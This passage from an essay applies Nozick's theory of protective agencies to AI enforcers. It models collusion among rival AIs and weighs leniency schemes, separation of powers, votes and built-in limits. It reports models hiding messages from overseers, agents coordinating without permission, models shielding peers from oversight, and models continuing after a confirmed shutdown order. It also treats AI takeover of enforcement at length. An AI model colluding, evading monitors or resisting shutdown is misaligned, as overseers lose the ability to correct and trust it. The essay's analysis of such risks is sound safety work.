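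Cowen and Sutter also show that peace between agencies doesn't guarantee justice. Suppose one agency represents a victim and another the man she accuses. Each can press its client's case or back down. Each does best if it presses and the other backs down, and both do worst if they both press, because then they fight. This leaves two stable outcomes, both peaceful. Either the man's agency backs down or the victim's does, and only the first outcome respects her rights. Both agencies have a reason to avoid a fight, but that doesn't determine which one backs down. Cowen and Sutter expect the stronger agency to get its way unless an arbitrator decides on the evidence.

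Hanson (2000), in *Law as a Regulated Private Good*, proposed a compromise in which private firms would enforce the law, judge disputes and offer clients a choice of rules, while a central government would defend the country and stop the firms from colluding. Hanson agreed with Friedman that outlaws would probably lose customers anyway, and with Caplan that the network might be weak. But he thought the harm from collusion could be so great that even a small chance of it would deter most people. He answered the objection that such a government would soon take on other tasks by arguing that public opinion could hold it to these two if people regarded nothing else as legitimate.

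The central government would have to be stronger than any likely coalition of agencies, so clients would again be under a power they couldn't leave. They might still be better off, because the government would have fewer occasions to interfere with them than an agency that judged their disputes would.

### Which arguments carry over to AIs

Caplan had several reasons to think that protective agencies would form only a weak network. Most crime is local, so agencies in Boston would seldom deal with agencies in Los Angeles. Every case is different, so a central court would save little money. Agencies would also patrol streets and guard buildings, and they could keep doing that work even if a network expelled them.

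Only the last of these looks strong for AIs. A thief using a computer can rob people in both cities on the same afternoon. An AI that can read a case file in seconds might also find it easy to put every dispute through one system. An AI with its own patrols could still protect people after the other AIs expelled it, but only if it survived their hostility.

AIs could easily arrange the separate contracts between pairs of agencies that Friedman describes, since five AIs would need only ten. But all five could just as easily make a single agreement. Friedman also hoped that there would be too many agencies to collude, which doesn't fit an industry where three companies have the leading models.

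Collusion among human firms often fails because they can't see one another's secret discounts. AIs might avoid this problem by showing one another their code or logs. An AI that could prove it was keeping a promise would be a more reliable partner in both arbitration and collusion.

Caplan and Stringham's argument also assumes that agencies want customers, since an agency undercuts a cartel to earn fees. An AI that gets nothing it wants from people gains nothing by treating them better than other AIs do. The AIs' goals therefore matter as well as their number, as in Thompson's model, where fleeing to a rival helps only if the rival would take less.

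Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, list the conditions that help collusion last:

- A small group deals with one another repeatedly, and each member can see what the others do.
- The stakes are high, and all members clearly gain.
- Newcomers find it hard to enter.
- Members can detect and punish anyone who breaks the agreement.
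- Outside monitoring is weak.

A handful of AIs that policed the same country for decades would meet most of these conditions unless people designed the arrangement to avoid them.

### Five equal AIs

Suppose five AIs each have 20% of the total strength in a territory and earn 100 a year from their clients. None can defeat the other four, but any three together have 60%, and there are ten ways to choose three.

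If three of the five AIs conquer the other two, they gain another 200 a year in total, or about 67 each. If each attacker loses the equivalent of 90 a year from the war, all three end up worse off. If each loses only 40, each still gains about 27 a year. Having several AIs therefore protects people only if no coalition strong enough to win would gain by conquering the rest.

The AIs may not need to fight a war to collude against their clients. Suppose all five agree that each will take an extra 30 a year from its own clients and turn away anyone who tries to switch. If one AI refuses and defends people against the others, it has 20% of the total strength against their 80%. If two refuse, they have 40% against 60%. The AIs defending people are the stronger side only if at least three refuse.

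How likely the AIs are to collude depends on whether they go wrong independently. Suppose each has a 20% chance of being willing to join an abusive coalition.

| Relationship between the AIs | Chance that at least three are willing |
|---|---|
| They go wrong independently | 6% |
| There is a 10% chance of a fault that all five share, and separate faults account for the rest | 11% |
| They are copies of one model | 20% |

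A single AI would also have a 20% chance of being abusive, so five copies are no safer than one. Five independent AIs are much safer, provided that each is more likely to refuse than to join. If each had a 60% chance of being willing to join, there would be a 68% chance that at least three were willing, so people would be slightly safer with one AI.

Independence also makes a conspiracy harder to start, because an AI seeking partners has to reveal its intentions to them. If it approaches two others at random, and each has a 20% chance of being willing, the chance that both are is 4%. In the other 96% of cases, at least one honest AI learns of the plan and can warn the others. An AI recruiting copies of itself faces less risk of exposure, because it can guess from its own inclinations how they will respond.

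A coalition of three is also fragile once it exists. If one member changes sides, the conspirators' share falls from 60% to 40%, so an honest pair could break up the coalition by winning over a single member. They would need something to offer that member, and a way to convince it that they would keep their word even though it had conspired against them.

### What tests on current AIs show

AIs can collude without planning to. Idowu and colleagues describe a simulation by Calvano and colleagues (2020) in which separate learning algorithms set prices in the same market. The algorithms couldn't communicate, and nobody had programmed them to cooperate, but they learned to keep prices above the competitive level. Idowu and colleagues also cite experiments in which language models hid messages in ordinary-looking text, and an overseer couldn't detect them.

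Testing one AI by itself can't reveal the kind of collusion seen in the pricing simulation. The five AIs in the example might each behave well alone but learn to overcharge together once they work side by side. The 6% in the table would then be too low. But keeping prices high is very different from agreeing to rob or imprison clients.

METR found that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had also coordinated with one another without permission. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026) reports that leading models sometimes acted to protect another model without being asked. An AI would be a poor check on its rivals if it shielded them from human overseers.

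Tests like these can show that separate AIs don't automatically act as independent checks, but not how often much stronger AIs would collude. A stronger AI might be better at hiding messages and finding willing partners. It might also be better at foreseeing that its partners would betray it, which is a reason not to conspire. Experiments on weaker models give little idea which effect would be larger.

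A test in which AIs collude shows something about what those AIs will do. A test in which they don't is harder to interpret, because they may be trustworthy or may have recognised the test. Experiments also can't offer an AI a real chance to rule a country with two other AIs, so they can't measure how many would accept it.

### Making collusion harder

The engineer Eric Drexler is more optimistic. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he asks what would make collusion a losing strategy even for a completely selfish superintelligence. He argues that people can easily avoid collusion among AIs that only answer questions, and that collusion gets harder the more the AIs differ in abilities, knowledge and roles. People could then have powerful AIs check one another's work without trusting any of them.

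Suppose a group of AIs can deceive people only if every member keeps quiet, and each has a 10% chance of revealing the truth. If they act independently, the chance that they all keep quiet is about 35% in a group of ten and about 4% in a group of 30. If they are copies that always act alike, the chance is 90% regardless of the group's size.

Drexler's case is strong for AIs that review a design or look for mistakes in an audit. People can ask each one separately, keep it from learning what the others said, and replace it afterwards. If one of them reveals a conspiracy, people can ignore the answers. AIs that enforce the law are much harder to keep apart because they have to deal with one another every day to settle disputes. They also have weapons, so an AI that reveals a conspiracy among them still needs enough allies to defeat the conspirators.

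Governments reward members of human cartels for confessing. In 2016, the European Commission fined a group of truck manufacturers €2.93 billion for fixing prices. The German manufacturer MAN had revealed the cartel, which saved it a fine of about €1.2 billion. Idowu and colleagues suggest treating AIs the same way, with immunity for the first one to report a conspiracy and smaller rewards for those that report later. Each conspirator then has a reason to confess before another does.

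Somebody must be able to provide such a reward and protect the AI that confesses. Punishing an AI is also difficult, because if a regulator bans it for colluding, its developer can change it slightly and release it under another name. Idowu and colleagues compare this to the ship of Theseus, whose owners replaced its planks one by one until people asked whether it was still the same ship. The regulator would do better to punish the developer, as long as the developer still controls the AI.

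New entrants can also break up collusion. Idowu and colleagues cite the French mobile phone market, where three companies had coordinated to avoid selling cheap plans. A fourth, Free Mobile, entered in 2012, and the others had to launch cheap brands too. A new AI enforcer would need chips and electricity as well as permission to enter. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and the essential parts of the chip industry across democratic countries, and keeping the most capable AI available to many parties. This would make it harder for any one developer or government to shut out the rest, though the owners of the chips could still form a cartel.

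AIs from separate developers may not be independent, because they learn from much of the same text and developers adopt one another's methods. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) mentions research suggesting that different language models may converge on similar internal representations, though later training can still make them behave differently. A government that wanted independent enforcers might have to pay for methods that developers would otherwise abandon as second best. Some of its AIs would then be weaker, which would make it harder to keep them evenly matched.

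Rules that keep AIs apart can also make it harder for them to check one another. Procurement officials often prefer sealed bids, because a firm can then undercut a cartel without the other members noticing in time to punish it. AIs that knew little about one another would likewise find it harder to enforce a conspiracy among themselves. But an AI meant to detect another's wrongful convictions has to see the other's case files. People could have one group of AIs enforce the law and a second group, with no weapons and no regular contact with the first, examine the files.

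### Dividing the work

Assigning different tasks to different AIs is a form of separation of powers. *The Digital Gorilla* applies this idea to society as a whole. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues argue that the most advanced AI systems have become a fourth centre of power, alongside the people, the state and businesses, and that each of the four should be able to check the others. Their model is James Madison's work on the American constitution, which set the branches and levels of government against each other. In their scheme, people can refuse to use an AI, the state can ban it or switch it off, and businesses can limit its abilities by controlling its training.

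All these checks come from outside the AI. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues accept that AIs differ, but they treat AI as one of the four actors and focus on its relations with the other three, so they don't say how one AI would restrain another. They also assume a working liberal democracy, so their proposal is most useful before any AI can defy the state, when a law could still require that no single AI hold every enforcement power.

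Suppose such a law gave investigation to one AI, trials to another and prisons to a third. A government could require this division, although Nozick expected a single agency to do all three. If each AI independently had a 10% chance of going along with persecuting an innocent person, the chance that all three would do so is 0.1%.

The division works less well against neglect. If each AI had a 10% chance of refusing to help members of an unpopular group, the chance that at least one refused would be about 27%, and one refusal is enough to leave a victim without justice. She also couldn't take her case to a different investigator. She would have exit only if more than one AI did each job.

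The AI that runs the prisons needs force, while the AI that runs the trials doesn't. If the jailer ignored an acquittal, the judge could do nothing by itself. At least one other armed AI would have to be willing to enforce the ruling, so dividing the work doesn't remove the need for rivals of comparable strength.

### The cost of keeping rivals

A war between AIs could do people more harm than an abusive monopoly. In the earlier comparison, with a 10% chance that an enforcer turns abusive, having rivals cut a client's expected loss by 2.5. If a war would add 1,000 to her loss, a one-in-400 chance of war is enough to cancel that benefit.

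*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) examines a similar danger between humans and AIs. Each side may have reason to strike first because it fears that the other will, even though war would be terrible for both. A treaty wouldn't solve this, since nobody would be left to sue whoever broke it. Salib and Goldstein suggest giving AIs the right to own property and make contracts, so that both sides would have many small, profitable trades to lose by going to war.

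Trade might keep the peace between AIs in the same way, but an AI that earns a lot from trading with another has less reason to quarrel with it over a mistreated client. Suppose an AI gains 50 a year from trade with a rival and would gain 3 a year in fees by taking in a client the rival has wronged. If the rival would stop trading in protest, the AI does better by turning the client away. The trade that makes war unlikely can also make AIs less willing to protect each other's clients, which is close to Cowen's original point.

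The number of AIs may also shrink. Like Nozick, Cowen and Sutter expect clients to leave agencies that keep backing down, and Sytsma's simulations show that a lead in AI can grow by itself. Coalitions could speed this up. In the example of five AIs with 100 each, suppose three conquer the other two and divide everything equally. Any two of the three can then conquer the last, leaving two AIs with 250 each. An AI that joins the first coalition, and is as likely as its partners to become the next victim, has a two in three chance of 250. That averages about 167, a gain of 67. An AI that foresaw this might still join unless it would lose more than 67 in the wars. It might also join because another would otherwise take its place and attack it.

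A limit on size would slow the drift. If no AI could protect more than 25 of a territory's 100 people, there would always be at least four. But somebody would have to enforce the limit against the AI trying hardest to grow. A client whose AI kept losing disputes might also find that all the better ones were full, and she would be stuck with hers so that other people could keep their alternatives. Nozick's theory doesn't allow such a limit either, because people have a right to join whichever agency will take them.

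## Could votes, freedom to move or built-in limits replace the power to change enforcer?

If people are free to join any agency that will take them, they may all end up under the same one. They could still try to make a single enforcer tolerable by moving between communities with different rules, voting on what the enforcer does, or building limits into it before it takes power. The table shows how far each of these would serve the four functions of exit under an AI monopolist.

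| Task | Freedom to move | Votes | Built-in limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect mistreatment | People can compare communities but not enforcers | A vote shows how many people object, but not who is suffering | The AI has to notice its own mistakes |
| Penalise it | A bad community loses members, but the enforcer loses nothing | Voters can't dismiss an AI that refuses to go | Nobody can |
| Let the individual escape it | She can leave her community but not the enforcer | She needs a majority on her side and an AI that obeys it | She depends on the AI to release her |
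| Resist it by force | The enforcer may defend her against her community, but nobody can defend her against the enforcer | Votes have no force of their own | Nobody can if the limits fail |

### A framework for many utopias

In the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick argues that the minimal state is inspiring as well as right, and his argument relies heavily on people's freedom to leave. He begins with a thought experiment in which you create a world and its people by imagining them. They can all do the same, so anyone who would rather live elsewhere leaves for a world of her own. If you make yourself an absolute monarch, your subjects will leave for a world just like yours but without you. A world lasts only if its inhabitants can't think of another lasting world they would prefer. Nozick calls a world that people may leave in this way an "association", and one that keeps some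 of them from leaving an "east-berlin".

Associations also compete for members. If your presence is worth 100 to each of several associations and one offers you 60, another gains by offering 70, and the offers rise towards 100. The associations can't agree to keep the offers low, because you can always imagine another bidder. Nozick concludes that each person receives about what she contributes, as in a competitive labour market.

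Real people can't create ideal neighbours and have to pay to move. Real communities sometimes attack one another or keep their members ignorant of the alternatives. Nozick still thinks a country could come fairly close to the thought experiment by letting many communities compete for members, an arrangement he calls the framework. He doubts that any one society would be best for Wittgenstein, Picasso, Frank Sinatra and the Buddha. Even if one were, he thinks people would be more likely to find it by trying out many communities and abandoning the bad ones than by designing it in advance.

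A community within the framework may be much stricter than the state around it. It may ban books or make its members share their income, because the members agreed to its rules when they joined. Nozick admits that this reasoning is weaker when a community changes its rules. Telling someone not to join is easier to defend than telling her to leave the place where she has spent her life and made her friends. He suggests that members write compensation for such changes into their contracts, and they could use the money to move.

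### Who guarantees the right to leave?

Nozick's framework needs a central authority to stop communities from conquering one another, settle their disputes, and enforce each person's right to leave. Enforcing that right takes judgement. A community may have paid for a doctor's training on the understanding that she would practise there, or it may want to punish someone who is about to leave. Children have to learn that other communities exist, but their own community may not want them to know about one with great sexual freedom a hundred miles away. An authority that decides such cases could stop almost anyone from leaving by ruling that they owe a debt or have committed a crime.

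People can't escape this authority by changing communities. Suppose a resident's community is worth 100 to her, the next best one is worth 95, and she would lose 8 by moving. Like the client in the earlier calculation, she will tolerate mistreatment of up to 13 before she leaves. If the enforcer takes 30 from everybody wherever they live, her community is worth 70 and the alternative 65, so she will still tolerate 70 − 65 + 8 = 13 from her community. The 30 doesn't affect her choice because she would lose it in either place, and neither would 60. Competition between communities therefore limits mistreatment by the communities, but not by the enforcer.

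Moving would help if the AI mistreated only the residents of one community and let them leave. Moving wouldn't help people the AI persecuted for their religion, because the AI could persecute them just as easily in their new homes.

Freedom to move might even suit an abusive enforcer. Washington Monthly quotes Hirschman's remark that the people who run a "lazy monopoly" may want to give "those whose voice might be uncomfortable" some opportunities to leave. Taylor recounts Hirschman's example of American inner cities, where desegregation allowed educated black families to move out and their old neighbourhoods lost many of their most active citizens. An AI might similarly help its critics found their own town, where it would still rule them but they would no longer live among the people it was abusing.

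Taylor is most hopeful about geographical exit between cities, or between the states of a federal country, where officials lose tax revenue when people leave. He thinks it restrains national governments much less, since only large companies and a global elite can easily escape them. In the United States, federal courts protect the right to move between states, so the states closely resemble Nozick's communities, which people can leave because a larger body guarantees their right to do so. As a check on national governments, Taylor recommends free migration between countries, and he repeats Kant's warning that a world state would be a "soulless despotism". An AI that ruled the whole world would be such a state, and migration couldn't restrain it.

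Nozick acknowledges the problem of controlling the central authority but says he has nothing special to add to the standard literature on federations and checks and balances. He would leave room for improvements, and perhaps let different parts of a country try slightly different frameworks. He hopes clients will choose agencies with good internal controls, which they can't do once there is only one agency. He says the framework is equivalent to the minimal state, so the body that guarantees the right to leave is the dominant agency from earlier in the book.

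Leaving these controls to other writers is more reasonable when the authority depends on human officials and soldiers than when it is an AI. But if the AI were just, the framework might work better than it could under people. The AI could tell everyone what each community was like, help with the cost of moving, and hold communities to their contracts. People would have much of what Nozick found inspiring, but only as long as the AI stayed just.

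### When voice works without exit

Voters can influence a government without leaving the country because they can remove officials who ignore them. Taylor thinks voice works best when backed by the threat of a penalty, and losing an election is a penalty politicians notice. He also cites Pettit's view that people have real power over a government to the extent that they could resist it successfully and everyone knows it. Neither elections nor revolts would threaten an AI monopolist.

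People who can't leave have more reason to complain. According to Taylor, Hirschman thought that voice is stronger when people have few opportunities for exit, as his example of the state school suggests. A single enforcer might therefore face a louder and better organised public than any of several competing agencies would, but it would still need a reason to respond.

Nozick's Tale of the Slave helps to show what a vote is worth when the ruler could ignore it. You are a slave whose treatment improves over nine stages. Your brutal master becomes kinder, and later lets you work in the city in return for three-sevenths of your wages. Then he lets his 10,000 other slaves vote on what all of you may do and how much of your earnings to take. They let you join their discussions, then cast a vote that counts only if they tie, and finally vote on the same terms as everyone else. Nozick asks which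 change made this no longer the tale of a slave.

Defenders of democracy can reply that by the end of Nozick's story you also share in the power over everyone else. But Nozick also says that you exchange your master for a new one with 10,000 heads if the old master can't take his power back, and this point is harder to answer when the master is an AI. Unless something in the AI itself prevented it, an AI monopolist could always take its power back, and the voters would only be advising it.

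In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the vote makes elites' promises believable because it is hard to take away. An AI monopolist could easily take it away, or keep it and ignore the results. Long describes how Augustus claimed to have restored the Roman Republic. On paper, the Senate and the people still held all authority, but Augustus ruled with the army's support.

Some armed bodies give back the power they seize. Long's example is the Turkish army, which repeatedly overthrew elected governments and then held elections, though no law allowed the coups or guaranteed the elections. He considers this pattern part of Turkey's actual constitution. An AI might return power even more reliably, but if it behaved like that army, it would still decide which governments the voters could have.

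An AI that wants to govern well has a reason to hold votes even though it could ignore them, since people know things about their own lives that it doesn't. Residents can tell it whether they would prefer quieter streets at night or lower taxes. But votes are a crude way to find out. David Friedman, whom Long quotes, imagines 10,000 people voting on which car they must all buy. None of them has much reason to study the cars, because one vote will hardly affect the result. An AI might learn more by asking people individually, and they would have more reason to think about their answers if it could give different people different things.

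### Minorities who always lose

In Nozick's story, your vote decides the matter only if the other 10,000 tie. They would tie about 0.8% of the time if each tossed a fair coin, and practically never if each had a 55% chance of voting against you. You can still try to persuade them, but an unpopular minority may have nothing to offer that the majority wants.

Taylor cites an argument that governments are more likely to heed the complaints of minorities concentrated in one region if those minorities have a firm right to secede. Secession is exit by a whole group, and it requires a government that will let the group go or can't stop it. Even with such a government, a minority scattered across the country couldn't use the right. Under an AI monopolist, a region that seceded with the AI's permission could form its own government, but it would have no protection if the AI later withdrew that permission.

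Obeying every vote could also make an AI more dangerous to a minority. If 90 of 100 people voted to seize the property of the other ten, human police officers might refuse, or act slowly and badly. A perfectly obedient AI would carry out the order quickly. Long argues that elections merely simulate competition within a monopoly. If agencies actually competed, the ten could take their fees to another one without asking the other 90. With only one enforcer, they need it to refuse some of the majority's orders.

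### The case for built-in limits

An AI that would never seize property unjustly, whoever told it to, would have built-in limits. If its values reliably ruled out all abuse, people wouldn't need to detect, punish, escape or resist abuse. If such values cut the chance that an enforcer turns abusive to 1%, the client in the earlier comparison would expect to lose 5.13 with rival agencies but only 0.88 without them.

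Built-in limits would also protect people whom exit protects badly or not at all, such as prisoners, outsiders and clients whom no other agency will take. If the AI were unable to remove the limits, they might also answer Pettit's objection, which applies to power even when its holder never misuses it. These are big advantages, and no amount of competition between agencies would provide all of them.

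Long thinks people who put their faith in constitutions often misunderstand them. Britain limits its government without a single written constitution, while the Soviet Union had a written constitution and hardly any limits. The continuing behaviour of officials and citizens is what restrains a government, so a constitution is not an "impersonal, miraculously self-enforcing robot". Because people have free will, no pattern of behaviour that depends on their choices is certain to last.

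Long says a constitution is not a robot, but an AI monopolist with reliable limits would be very like one. He argues that no ruler without superhuman powers can compel everyone to obey, so even a dictator relies on other people's cooperation. An AI monopolist wouldn't need that cooperation. Its rules would remain in force as long as it followed them, whatever anyone else did, so a corrupt general or a lazy judge couldn't undermine them.

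But the public couldn't undermine them either. When a human constitution requires something terrible, people can stop cooperating with it, as many Americans did when they hid escaped slaves from officials enforcing the law. In Long's sense, the constitution of a country under an AI monopolist would consist almost entirely of the AI's own conduct, so people could change it only if the AI let them.

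### What developers write down

Developers already publish rules for how their models should behave. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks its models to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic. The company judges legitimacy partly by whether the power remains subject to checks and whether people can undo it later. In a similar document, the Model Spec, OpenAI rules out using its models for persecution or mass surveillance.

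An AI monopolist would by definition fail Anthropic's test, because nobody could undo its power. A rule that covered only coups and fraud might not be enough, because Nozick's dominant agency gains its position through clients' free choices. A model could help with every step of that process without breaking such a rule.

Long's distinction between what a document requires and what people do applies to models too. Developers train a model to follow the text, then have to find out how well the training worked. In the shutdown tests described earlier, some models confirmed that an order to stop was genuine and carried on anyway. Anthropic asks its models not to undermine human oversight because training is imperfect and people may need to correct mistaken values. That request is sensible for a model that people can still retrain, but the reasoning behind it also counts against giving a model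 permanent power on the strength of its values.

### Would an AI limit itself?

An AI might adopt limits even if nobody built them in. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson 2025), an earlier version of the paper about AIs that skim or steal, points out that rulers have sometimes restricted their own powers to encourage their subjects to invest. An AI that wants what people produce could likewise commit to a fixed tax schedule, due process before it takes anything, or a cap on the share it takes.

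For example, suppose people produce 100 when the AI may take whatever it likes, and it takes 60. With a limit of half, they produce 140 if they trust the limit, and the AI gets 70. If they have doubts and produce only 115, it gets 57.5, which is less than it got without the limit. The AI gains from the limit only if people trust it enough to produce more than 120.

A king could make such a promise more believable by giving a parliament control over taxes. If an AI gave somebody the power to enforce its promise, it would no longer be a monopolist. It could instead change its own values so that it no longer wanted to break the promise, but people would have to take its word that it had done so. It could also build a record of keeping its promises, which would give people some reason to trust it as long as it had more to gain from their future work than from taking everything now.

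Thompson also considers an AI that needs nothing from people but harms them as a side effect, much as a factory pollutes a river. People might pay it to stop, and would have reason to offer more for worse harm, but it is unclear what they could offer an AI that needs nothing, or who would enforce the deal. The AI would also have no reason to limit itself for the sake of higher production, so people would depend entirely on the values it already had.

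### A mistake nobody can correct

Nozick doubts that anyone can write principles in advance that handle every situation correctly. We can often recognise an exception to a rule even if we couldn't have listed it beforehand. An AI that may never enter a home without a warrant would have to wait outside while a child inside screams for help. Its designers could let it make exceptions, but then the limit would be only as reliable as the AI's judgement about when to make them. Legal systems cope by combining rules with judgement, and higher courts or legislatures can correct the worst results.

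Without such correction, a long list of rules is likely to include a bad one, even if each rule is probably right. If an AI has 100 built-in rules and each has an independent 99% chance of being right, there is about a 63% chance that at least one is wrong. Most mistakes would presumably be minor. But Nozick thinks it would be silly to design institutions as if everything will turn out as well as it can, and relying on an AI's values with no means of correcting them comes close to doing this.

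Some mistakes become apparent only to later generations. Nozick imagines cavemen deciding on the best possible society for all time, and asks whether our reasons for smiling at them also apply to us. The American constitution barred Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808, and barred any amendment to that clause before then. Congress banned the trade as soon as it could. If the clause had had no expiry date and an AI monopolist had enforced it, the trade might still be legal.

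Designers could instead let people amend the limits by a vote, and give the AI values that make it respect the result. They would then have to decide how large a majority to require. If an amendment takes 51 of 100 votes, the majority can remove a minority's rights. If it takes 91, any ten people can block such an amendment, but ten people who profit from a mistake in the limits can also block its correction. Making rights easier to add than to remove would help protect minorities from the majority, but a badly drafted right, such as one that made fraud almost impossible to punish, would be very hard to remove.

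The AI would also have to judge whether an amendment was genuine. It should presumably reject one that passed because somebody had bribed the vote counters. If it could also reject an amendment because the voters held false beliefs, it could find a reason to reject almost any change. An AI with a mistaken value would be especially likely to think that voters who wanted to correct that value were misinformed.

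Designers might therefore give the AI a built-in limit based on Nozick's rule that a dominant agency may not forbid people to join a competitor. If an AI monopolist followed this rule, people who discovered a flaw in its other limits could eventually build an enforcer without that flaw. But they could also build a much worse one, and the AI would have to let that enforcer grow until it was too strong to defeat, even if the AI's own clients asked it to step in.
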